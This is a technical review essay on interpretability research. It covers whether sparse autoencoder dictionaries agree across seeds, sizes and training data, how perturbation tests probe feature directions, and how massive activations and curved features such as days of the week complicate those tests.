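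Dependence on a dataset is only part of the problem, because an SAE would still learn the four compounds from unlimited, perfectly balanced data. Whether a method uses the model's response matters more. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues needs a large dataset but also uses the model's responses.

Perturbation tests also depend on data. Of the candidate directions that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim test, only the MELBO directions come from the model's response. The SAE and contrastive directions come from datasets, so the test can reject bad directions but cannot find good ones missing from the candidates.

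The calculations below illustrate how the examples work as perturbation tests. They do not appear in the post or the July exchange, and their assumptions are simplified to keep the arithmetic short.

In the coloured-shapes example, suppose the starting activation contains none of the four objects, and the directions for red, blue, square and circle are still perpendicular. If later layers do not respond to a push until its component along one of the directions they read reaches 0.5, the table gives the length of push needed to get a response, depending on what they read.

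| Direction of the push | Model reads colour and shape separately | Model reads the four compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Red square | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Even mixture of red square and blue circle | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Testing pushes towards both red and red square clearly shows whether the model uses colour and shape separately or as compounds, which the activations alone could not show. If the model uses them separately, red needs the smaller push, because a push towards red square divides its length between two features. If it uses compounds, red square needs the smaller push.

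But the researcher may have only the SAE's compounds. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's main test compares two candidate directions with mixtures of the two. The candidates count as privileged if the mixtures need a larger push. In both columns of the table, an even mixture of red square and blue circle needs 1.41 times the push that either compound needs, so the compounds would pass the test even if the model used only colours and shapes.

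This problem also arises without sharp thresholds. In the formula that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit, the response depends on the sum of the push's components along the features, each raised to the power p. If the model weights colours and shapes equally, two compounds with no colour or shape in common get exactly the same p as two true features. A high p can therefore show that later layers treat the candidates differently from their mixtures, but it doesn't show that the candidates are the smallest units. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's preliminary searches similarly suggested that a p above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a feature.

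Softer thresholds also make it harder to compare red with red square. Under the same formula, if the model is equally sensitive to red and square, their even mixture needs

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times the push that either needs alone. The factor is 1.41 when thresholds are perfectly sharp and 1 when p is 2. At p = 2.3, close to the typical value for contrastive directions in language models, it is only 1.05. A modest difference in sensitivity can hide an effect of that size. For example, if red needs a push of 0.5 and square needs 0.6, red square needs 0.57, so it would look like a better candidate than square. Scaling each direction by its own threshold, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do, removes this difficulty, but only for a researcher who already has the directions for red and square.

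**Ten neurons approximating x².** Give w a length of 1. A push of length ε in a direction u (also of length 1) changes the output by

ε (w · u)

The response is ε along w, exactly zero along the nine perpendicular directions, and typically about 0.32ε along a random direction. The test identifies w as the direction with the largest response, but a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to w still produces 90 per cent of that response. Finding w itself therefore requires a search for the maximum, which a single gradient can replace in this case.

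**80,000 functions in 40,000 neurons.** Assume that each function reads its ten neurons with weights of equal size, and that the layer writes each result to the residual stream along its own random direction. A push of length 1 along the direction that one function reads changes that function's result by 1. It also changes the results of about 190 other functions, which share one of the ten neurons, by about 0.1 each. The total change in the residual stream has a length of about

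√(1 + 190 × 0.1²) = 1.70

A push along one of the nine unread directions of the same ten neurons does not change the function's own result, but it still disturbs the function's neighbours and changes the residual stream by √1.9, or 1.38. A random push across all 40,000 neurons changes it by about 1.41. The directions that had no effect in the ten-neuron example now look like any others, and the direction the function reads stands out by only about 20 per cent.

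A search for the largest response would do worse. The residual stream has 10,000 dimensions, so at least 30,000 of the 40,000 dimensions of neuron space have no effect on it. A random push confined to the remaining 10,000 changes the residual stream by about √8 (2.83), well above the 1.70 for a direction that a function reads, so the search would end on a blend of many functions. The squared response at this point is a quadratic form, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim show that such a response cannot single out more directions than there are dimensions.

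The result changes if later layers correct errors. Suppose they ignore any change in a function's result smaller than 0.5. A push of 0.5 along the direction that the function reads is enough to get a response. A push spread evenly over the same ten neurons in an unread direction changes each neighbouring result by only a tenth of its length, so it must be about 5 long to get a response. The test could easily tell the two directions apart from this tenfold difference. Whether perturbations can resolve the superposed example therefore depends on whether the model has the kind of error correction that the experiments are meant to detect.

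Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoid part of this difficulty by perturbing the residual stream instead of the neurons. Neuron directions that a layer's output weights don't read never reach the residual stream. The stream may still contain other directions that no later layer reads, but perturbing it along one of those should produce no response.

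## Do dictionaries trained on activations agree with one another?

The examples in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* show that a dictionary can be wrong, but not how often real dictionaries are wrong. One way to investigate is to train several SAEs on the same model and compare them. Dictionaries that differ in random starting point, size or training text match only in part, which suggests that a layer's activations don't determine a single set of features.

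### Same data, different random seed

SAE training starts from random weights determined by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026, first posted in January 2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the neurons in one middle layer of Pythia-160M. Both training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed.

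Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair them up between dictionaries. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. For each kind of direction, they computed the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of latents met this standard, and 30 per cent did in dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

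A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so this is a fairly lenient standard. Most pairs were either close matches or nearly unrelated.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the fitted trend levelled off above zero. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell active from inactive passages 86.5 per cent of the time. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10.

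The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty λ Σ |zᵢ| than for the newer TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. Earlier studies had found that more than 90 per cent of latents in GPT-2 recurred across seeds, but they used the older design and smaller dictionaries.

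### Larger and smaller dictionaries

A larger dictionary might just divide a smaller one's latents more finely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error.

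Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error when added to it, so they held information that the smaller SAE lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were new in this sense. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the 768-latent SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Latents above the threshold usually increased the error, because the combined SAE then represented the same thing twice.

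The larger dictionaries also contained latents that combined several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their large SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

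The example of the coloured shapes predicts this result, but the result doesn't show that the parts are the model's own units. The meta-SAE captured only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. A model that recalls facts about him may well need a unit for him, just as GPT-2 has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan".

### Different training text

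Changing the training text affects agreement between dictionaries more than changing the seed does. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares SAEs trained on GPT-2 small under different conditions. A latent counts as matched if the other dictionary contains a decoder direction whose similarity to the latent's own is above a fixed threshold.

| What differed between the two SAEs | Latents with a match |
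|---|---|
| Seed only, 3,072 latents | 83% |
| Seed only, 12,288 latents | 55% |
| 16 or 64 latents active at once | 43% |
| Text: the Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| Text: OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| Text: OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| Text: TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |

The first three rows are for SAEs trained on OpenWebText. TinyStories consists of simple children's stories, so a dictionary trained on it probably has few latents for legal or technical text. But the Pile and RedPajama are both broad collections, and fewer than a third of latents matched even for these. Every row used the same model, so much of the difference between these dictionaries comes from the training text. Heimersheim raised this kind of concern about Wikipedia latents.

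A dictionary can also miss something the model uses because of the text it was trained on. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" in chat models that affects whether they decline a request. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B, found that SAEs trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable latents. An SAE trained on chat data did better, and its latents were more useful for steering refusals.

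*FaithfulSAE* (2025) describes one possible remedy, which is to train SAEs on text the model generates from only a start-of-text marker. Their dictionaries reportedly agree more across seeds, but the method removes only the dependence on an outside dataset.

### Random networks and plain clustering

Heap and colleagues suggest that the readable latents they found in networks with random weights reflect structure in the text, which survives the random layers. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of sparse features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

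Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse list z is the same, so an SAE can still recover it. In small experiments, random layers with ReLUs also seemed to preserve this structure and sometimes strengthen it. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

Another common argument for SAEs is that they reconstruct activations well. Heimersheim had considered this fairly solid evidence that activations are sums of sparse features. He tested the argument by comparing SAEs with k-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. Clustering involves no sums or superposition, but it explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance, about as much as the older type of SAE and less than the better ones.

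Those figures are from the corrected version of Heimersheim's comparison. Commenters had noticed that the first version mixed two definitions of explained variance. He concluded that the corrected result is evidence neither for nor against SAEs. One commenter found that in GPT-2 a TopK SAE with four active latents does about as well as clustering, so SAEs with dozens of active latents do capture more. But good reconstruction alone cannot establish that the activations consist of features in superposition, because clustering reconstructs them nearly as well without assuming that they do.

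### Latents for "reasoning"

Even when a latent captures something real, its label may be wrong. Several research groups had identified "reasoning features" by finding latents that were more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 best candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent, such as "Wait" or "Let", into text with no reasoning in it.

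Inserting tokens raised the activity of 45 to 90 per cent of the candidate latents, depending on the combination. This range includes small effects and uses the insertion method that worked best for each latent. In the 14 main combinations, 23 to 66 per cent of the candidates showed large effects.

Ma and colleagues then gave 248 of the remaining latents to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For each latent, Gemini had up to ten rounds to write ordinary text that activated it and to paraphrase real reasoning so that it did not activate. A casual complaint about a noisy coffee machine, for example, activated one latent. Gemini classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard is deliberately strict, and many useful detectors might fail it. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many latents or represented nonlinearly.

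They give a mathematical reason to expect such latents. Suppose reasoning text produces a fixed cue, such as the word "Wait", with strength 1 along one direction. It also produces a part that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, with a total strength of about 1 spread over 100 other directions, so each component is typically about 0.1. If the directions are already known and perpendicular, the SAE's sparsity penalty shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any smaller than that to zero. When λ is 0.4, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64 per cent of its squared length, while the varying part keeps about 1 per cent.

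Comparing seeds would not expose this problem, because a latent for "Wait" could appear in every dictionary.

### Why dictionaries disagree

Dictionaries may disagree because the model has no discrete features for the SAEs to find, but they can also disagree when such features exist. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment improves), so training runs with different seeds reach different ones.

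Reconstruction error gives researchers little help in choosing the best of these solutions. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) trained five SAEs on a middle layer of the image model DINOv2. All five left between 10.4 and 10.5 per cent of the variance unexplained. Yet when Li removed a latent and, separately, its closest match in another SAE, the effects on the model's output were similar for only 12 per cent of pairs.

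Dictionaries can also divide the same region of activation space differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) built an artificial example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They placed 20 in a single plane and let the other 80 point anywhere. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time. All 20 features were real by construction, so a latent's failure to recur does not show that the feature is absent.

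GPT-2 shows a similar pattern. Latents that rarely recur occupy fewer dimensions than those that usually do, and they span much the same space from seed to seed even though their individual directions differ. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests an explanation. Only reordering or rescaling the latents leaves an SAE exactly equivalent, but latents that are often active together can be replaced by mixtures of one another that work almost as well. A curved feature could have the same effect, since there are many ways to cut a curve into segments. This doesn't show which explanation holds for a particular latent, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all unstable latents arise this way.

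### Are the latents that recur the real ones?

Disagreement between dictionaries would matter much less if the latents they all share were the model's features and the rest were not. Gerasimov and colleagues provide the most direct test of this. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a latent whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent.

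Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting some stable latents from the reconstruction damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than deleting unstable ones. They deleted the two kinds in separate runs, removing four times as many unstable latents because these were active less often. Unstable latents tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

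They also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable group largely disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Recurrence therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one, which description scores may not do. This is good evidence that stable latents reflect something the model learned.

Recurrence across seeds is weaker evidence that the latents are the model's units. The share of stable latents depends on the kind of SAE. It was 81 per cent with the older sparsity penalty, but those SAEs had worse reconstruction. All 96 SAEs were also trained on the same text, and the comparison across datasets suggests that many latents would not recur if the text changed. Recurrence also does not rule out compounds. In the example of the coloured shapes, SAEs trained from every seed should learn the same four compounds, even if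 the model uses colour and shape separately.

Li's experiments from November 2026 test whether matched latents have similar effects on a model's output. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, paired their latents by decoder direction, and removed each latent and its partner in separate runs. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes in the output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. The share that passed was 12 per cent in the middle layer of the image model DINOv2, 41 per cent in a late layer of SigLIP, another image model, and 70 per cent in a late layer of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or used an SAE with random decoder directions. Because the experiments used image models, the percentages may not carry over to language models.

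Latents with similar directions did not always have similar effects. In the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities both above 0.7 failed, partly because two latents can add the same direction on different parts of an image. In the three settings, 50, 211 and 368 of the 640 latents that Li sampled passed with their partners in all four other SAEs.

Those latents are better candidates for true features than ones that only point the same way. But Li could predict nearly every result without running the later layers, by checking whether the two latents add almost the same vectors to the activations. That rule was wrong for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in any setting. Passing the test therefore mostly shows that two SAEs have found the same piece of the activations, which the model may still divide differently.

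## What the shape of activation space does to perturbations

In the July exchange, Daniel suggested that true features might take a very pathological form in activation space. That could describe three problems. First, a few very large coordinates can make ordinary distances and angles misleading. Second, a perturbation can create activations that real text never produces, so the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works. Third, features may not correspond to directions at all, in which case perturbing activations along directions is the wrong experiment. The evidence is good for the first two problems and much weaker for the third, although some features do seem to need several directions.

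### Sparse features leave most of the space empty

Superposition gives activation space an odd shape. Heimersheim, who credits Dmitry Vaintrob with the idea, illustrates it with a toy model that has eight features in three dimensions. If only one feature can be active at a time, every activation lies on one of eight lines through the origin. If two are active, it lies on one of 28 planes, one for each pair. If three are active, their directions usually span the whole space, so an activation can lie anywhere. Heimersheim thinks the middle case best resembles a language model, because he expects the number of active features to be much larger than one and much smaller than the number of dimensions.

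A straight line from an activation on one plane to an activation on another touches the first plane only at its start and the second only at its end, because a line that doesn't lie inside a plane can cross it only once. The line may cross other planes on the way, but nearly all of it runs through points that the model never produces. A line from the first activation stays on the first plane only if it moves along the two features that are already active.

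In a real model the limit would be softer. Heimersheim imagines about 100 active features, give or take 20, so activations fill something like a union of 80- to 120-dimensional subspaces. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 2.4 per cent (100/4,096) of its squared length inside any one 100-dimensional subspace. A random perturbation therefore points almost entirely out of the allowed region. Switching on one extra feature is much less drastic, because 101 active features is still a normal number.

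Heimersheim draws three predictions from this picture, and none of them fit well with what researchers observe. The first is that the perturbed activations in experiments that found activation plateaus, including his own, should have been severely out of distribution, meaning unlike anything real text produces. He wrote that this made him even more confused about the results.

Error correction might explain part of the puzzle. In the earlier 4,096-dimensional example, the activation had 100 active features and the threshold was 0.5. At a point 30 per cent of the way from one such activation to another, unrelated one, about 95 of the first activation's features would still count as active, and only about 5 of the second's.

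His second prediction is that steering, which adds a direction to an activation to change the output, should also be severely out of distribution unless the direction combines features that are already active. Yet models tolerate a good deal of steering. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a test that added the directions of three SAE latents at once. At one strength, the activation became 1.56 times as long and turned by about 47 degrees, and an automatic check flagged none of the 72 completions as degenerate. However, the text was much less likely under the unsteered model, and at twice that strength the check flagged every completion.

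The third prediction is that, in the 4,096-dimensional example, a probe's score should reflect only interference when its feature is inactive and jump to about 1 when the feature is active. Heimersheim notes that in practice most tokens get a non-negligible score. The probe may measure several features at once, or the feature (he mentions deception) may always be active in the tested text. Features that vary by degree would also produce this pattern.

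### A few coordinates can dominate the rest

Even a perturbation that stays in the allowed region can be hard to measure. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first reporting, in 2021, that certain dimensions of GPT-2's activations take extremely large values. Later work distinguished these outlier dimensions from massive activations, which are even larger, appear on only a few tokens and hardly depend on the text. The usual criterion, from 2024, defines a massive activation as a coordinate with magnitude above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median in the same vector.

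Newer models still have massive activations. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts and found that 20 met the criterion. A model's largest activation depended more on its family and design than on its size. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, had maxima 14 to 23 times lower than comparable ordinary models.

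| Model | Largest value | Median size in the same vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |

To see what this does to a perturbation, suppose one coordinate is 1,000 and all the others together have a norm of 50. The whole vector then has a length of about 1,001, and a rotation of 5 degrees moves its tip by

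2 × 1,001 × sin(2.5°) ≈ 87

This displacement is larger than everything else in the vector. On an ordinary token whose activation has a norm of 50, the same rotation moves the activation by only about 4.

Rotating towards the large coordinate itself can erase all the other coordinates. The vector starts only 2.9 degrees from that axis, so a rotation of 2.9 degrees is enough to do this. A rotation of 5 degrees overshoots the axis and leaves a remainder of about 37 that points the opposite way. A researcher might conclude that the model is very sensitive to the large coordinate, when the damage came from losing the other coordinates.

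Adding a fixed amount instead of rotating does not make tokens comparable either. In most current models, each attention or feed-forward block first rescales its input h to a fixed length, using an operation called RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of dimensions. A push of 10 is a fifth of the length of the ordinary vector, but only a hundredth of the length of the large one, so after rescaling it nearly vanishes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that rescaling turns tokens with massive activations into nearly constant inputs. Later layers receive almost the same vector from them whatever the text, as if it were one of the model's fixed parameters.

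Massive activations often sit on the first token. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturb the last of five tokens, which probably avoids the worst cases, but outlier dimensions can still distort their controls. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two principal components can account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the layers with very large values. In Llama-3-8B, it takes hundreds of components to account for that much. Perturbing along the first PCA direction is therefore a very different control in GPT-2 or Qwen2.5-1.5B than in Llama-3-8B.

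Large shared components also make cosine similarity a poor check on whether an intervention was realistic. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that natural activations in Gemma 3 at the same position in different prompts mostly had similarities between 0.997 and 1. A similarity of 0.997 corresponds to an angle of 4.4 degrees, so a 5-degree rotation in that setting exceeds most of the natural variation.

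There is also a way for a perturbation to create a massive activation. Sun and colleagues traced the large values to one or two early blocks. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward part of the second layer responds to one particular direction s in its rescaled input, roughly as

output ≈ λ (s · h)²

with a very large λ for the few coordinates that spike. Doubling the input's component along s quadruples the output. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, go further and find that a single input coordinate controls whether the spike appears. A push there, before the block in question, could switch on a massive activation at an ordinary token. The test would then report an extremely sensitive direction. It would be right that the model's machinery depends on this direction, but the direction need not represent anything in the text.

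Researchers disagree about whether models need these values. Sun and colleagues suppressed them without making language modelling worse, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that was trained with a different optimizer and lacks the usual outliers. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models in which the outlier reappeared inside a separate, protected channel added for their answers. Either way, the large values are a measurement problem and don't imply that features aren't directions. Researchers can correct for them by leaving out the affected tokens or scaling each direction by how much it normally varies.

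### Circles and curves

A harder case is a feature that really takes up more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently, but a circle is irreducible because the two coordinates of a point on it constrain each other.

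"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for multi-dimensional features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the groups for days of the week and months of the year formed circles in calendar order. The paper then tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions such as what day is two days from Monday. In early layers, replacing the day's position on the circle with another day's and setting the rest of the activation to its average changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When Mistral's activation was moved to points throughout the disc inside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

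Such circles may be rare or hard to find. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents and could not explain why so few had an interpretable multidimensional shape.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a more twisted shape in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To break lines in text of fixed width, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a curve that winds through six dimensions. A linear probe still predicts the count very well, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so a good linear fit doesn't mean that the model represents the count along a single direction. Replacing an activation's position in those six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke lines.

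Gurnee and colleagues argue that representing a count along a rippled curve is a good compromise between a straight line, on which neighbouring counts are hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for each count, which would take 150 dimensions. They can also describe the curve as ten latents, each active over a range of counts and overlapping with its neighbours, so here a list of directions and a curve describe the same object.

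A straight push works poorly on curved shapes like these. For example, if the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees, then Tuesday is at 51 and Thursday at 154. Starting from Monday, a push of 0.48 at right angles to the radius turns the activation halfway to Tuesday. But no push in this direction, however large, can turn it by 90 degrees or more, because the circle curves away from the line of the push. Starting from Thursday, the same push turns the activation back towards Wednesday, so the direction doesn't consistently mean "later".

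Averaging makes this worse. Suppose a researcher builds a contrastive direction for "one day later" by averaging the differences between all seven pairs of consecutive days. The differences go once around the circle and return to the start, so their average is zero.

The line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where a tiny movement changes the angle a lot. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B along such lines, late in the model. Probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any day. When they steered along a curve fitted through the days instead, probability moved smoothly from each day to the next. For days, the total deviation from the model's natural outputs along the path was 0.93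 on straight lines and 0.34 on the curve. Across days, months, letters and ages, it was on average 2.8 times as large on straight lines.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (October 2026) found little evidence that the model uses the parts of the circle between the days. They steered Llama 3.1 8B around the same kind of curve, but at layer 2, so that most of the model still had to process the result. This time the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. They also measured how much tiny changes at layer 2 affect layer 28, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one around each day, stretching outwards from the centre like spokes.

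Gupta and colleagues next looked for anything the model might represent in the gaps between days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours, which suggested that the circle might encode the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found the shift too, but it was at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases about the weather caused similar shifts. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by about a minute, whereas a push of the same size along an "early–late" direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

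Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps in the ring either, because it moved activations towards the centre rather than around the ring. In ordinary web text, activations for one day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven separate clusters remained.

The days of the week, the best-known circular feature in language models, may be closer to seven ordinary directions that happen to form a circle. This is encouraging for perturbation tests, because the model's response revealed something that fitting a curve to the activations had hidden. But this is only one feature, and the days of the week are discrete to begin with, whereas a feature such as colour might well be continuous. The model's scores for day names also accounted for part of the pattern in sensitivity, and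 Gupta and colleagues say it is not yet clear that low sensitivity reliably marks naturally occurring activations.

### When a perturbation leaves the distribution

Perturbations often create activations that don't occur naturally, and curved features are only one reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, then (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They also found that three common methods, including SAE reconstruction and pushing activations along a difference of averages, shift activations away from the natural distribution in real networks.

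Moving an activation outside its normal distribution is harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built small examples in which such a pathway produces exactly the output a researcher hoped to see, so the experiment appears to confirm a wrong explanation. This is hard to detect in real networks because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

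The possibility that a model is only reacting to unfamiliar activations would be a serious objection to reading meaning into the response to one push, but it matters less when comparing feature directions with random directions. In the union-of-subspaces picture, a random push takes the activation almost entirely outside the allowed region, while a push along a feature adds one more active feature and nearly stays inside. If models mainly reacted to unfamiliar activations, random pushes should have the larger effect, whereas error correction predicts that feature pushes will. A larger effect from feature pushes would therefore make general disruption an unlikely explanation, although an unusual pathway could still cause the response to any particular direction.

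### Small subspaces instead of single directions

Circles and curves break the rule of one direction per feature, but the ones described here still lie in small flat subspaces. A day's position on its circle takes two dimensions and a character count takes six, out of thousands. This suggests a modest change to the tools. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, a paper from the company Goodfire, replace the single directions of an SAE with blocks of directions. Their model of an activation x is

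x = Σ z_g D_g

where each D_g is a block of b directions, z_g is a list of b numbers that gives a position within the block, and only a few blocks are active at once. An SAE is roughly the special case b = 1. The method limits how many blocks are active but leaves the position inside an active block free.

On artificial data made by adding together known shapes such as circles and spheres, blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of each shape's variance, while a TopK SAE recovered about 53 per cent because it broke each shape into pieces. In the vision model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that most concepts had two to four dimensions. In their summary of the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that blocks with room for 16 dimensions rarely used more than about four.

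These figures come from vision models, where a concept could plausibly have several dimensions because objects vary in position, angle and lighting. They may not carry over to language. They also describe features of the activations, so the objections to SAEs apply to them.

Blocks would be a particular problem for a test based on the exponent p. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim get p = 2 when a model responds only to the size of a perturbation and not to its individual directions. A model that responded equally in every direction within a two-dimensional block would give p = 2 for any two perpendicular directions in it, so the test would show no privileged direction even though the block was a genuine feature. To detect the block, a researcher would have to compare all of it with random subspaces of the same dimension.

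Activations may also hold information that no sum of directions or blocks captures. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that models also encode how features combine, so that "surprise" with "birthday" differs from "surprise" with "diagnosis" in a way that addition misses. Claflin trained an SAE on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's errors from its latents, using weighted sums of latents and products of pairs of latents. The second network removed 23 per cent of the error, but the weighted sums accounted for 95.5 per cent of that correction and the products for 4.5 per cent.

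In a version that trained everything together, the weighted sums alone reduced the disturbance to the model's predictions by 50.9 per cent, and adding the products raised the reduction to 51.9 per cent. Claflin also found that changing one of the product-based features had a non-additive effect on formal and emotional words, so the products may capture something real. But products of pairs are only one kind of nonlinear structure, and most of what this SAE missed still consisted of directions.

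## Perturbing real activations: plateaus, sensitive directions and baselines

Rotating one of GPT-2 small's early activations in a random direction barely changes the model's predictions until the rotation reaches about 40 degrees. Error correction would produce an activation plateau like this, and it would also make the plateau end sooner when the activation is pushed along a feature. Researchers have found plateaus in many models, but it has been harder to establish that they end sooner along features, because the result depends heavily on which random directions are used for comparison.

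### Plateaus around real activations

In their *Interim research report* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel ran GPT-2 small on ten-token snippets of web text. They took the residual stream at the last token, just after the first of the model's 12 layers, rotated it without changing its length, and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. Real activations had a plateau, where small rotations changed the predictions little. Heimersheim and Mendel then repeated the test with artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance (how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together) as real ones. These had no plateau, and the divergence rose as soon as the rotation began.

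Some of the flatness comes from the KL divergence itself. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found a step-like curve even when they perturbed activations right before the model converts them into token scores, where no later layer is left to correct anything. To see why, suppose the model gives two tokens equal probability and a perturbation raises one token's score by δ. The divergence is then

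log cosh(δ/2)

which is 0.005 for δ = 0.2 and 0.43 for δ = 2. A change ten times as large produces 87 times the divergence, so small changes look like nothing at all. The L2 distance at a late layer avoids this distortion. Measured that way, the plateau is a gentle slope followed by a steep one, so the later layers do respond to small pushes, only weakly.

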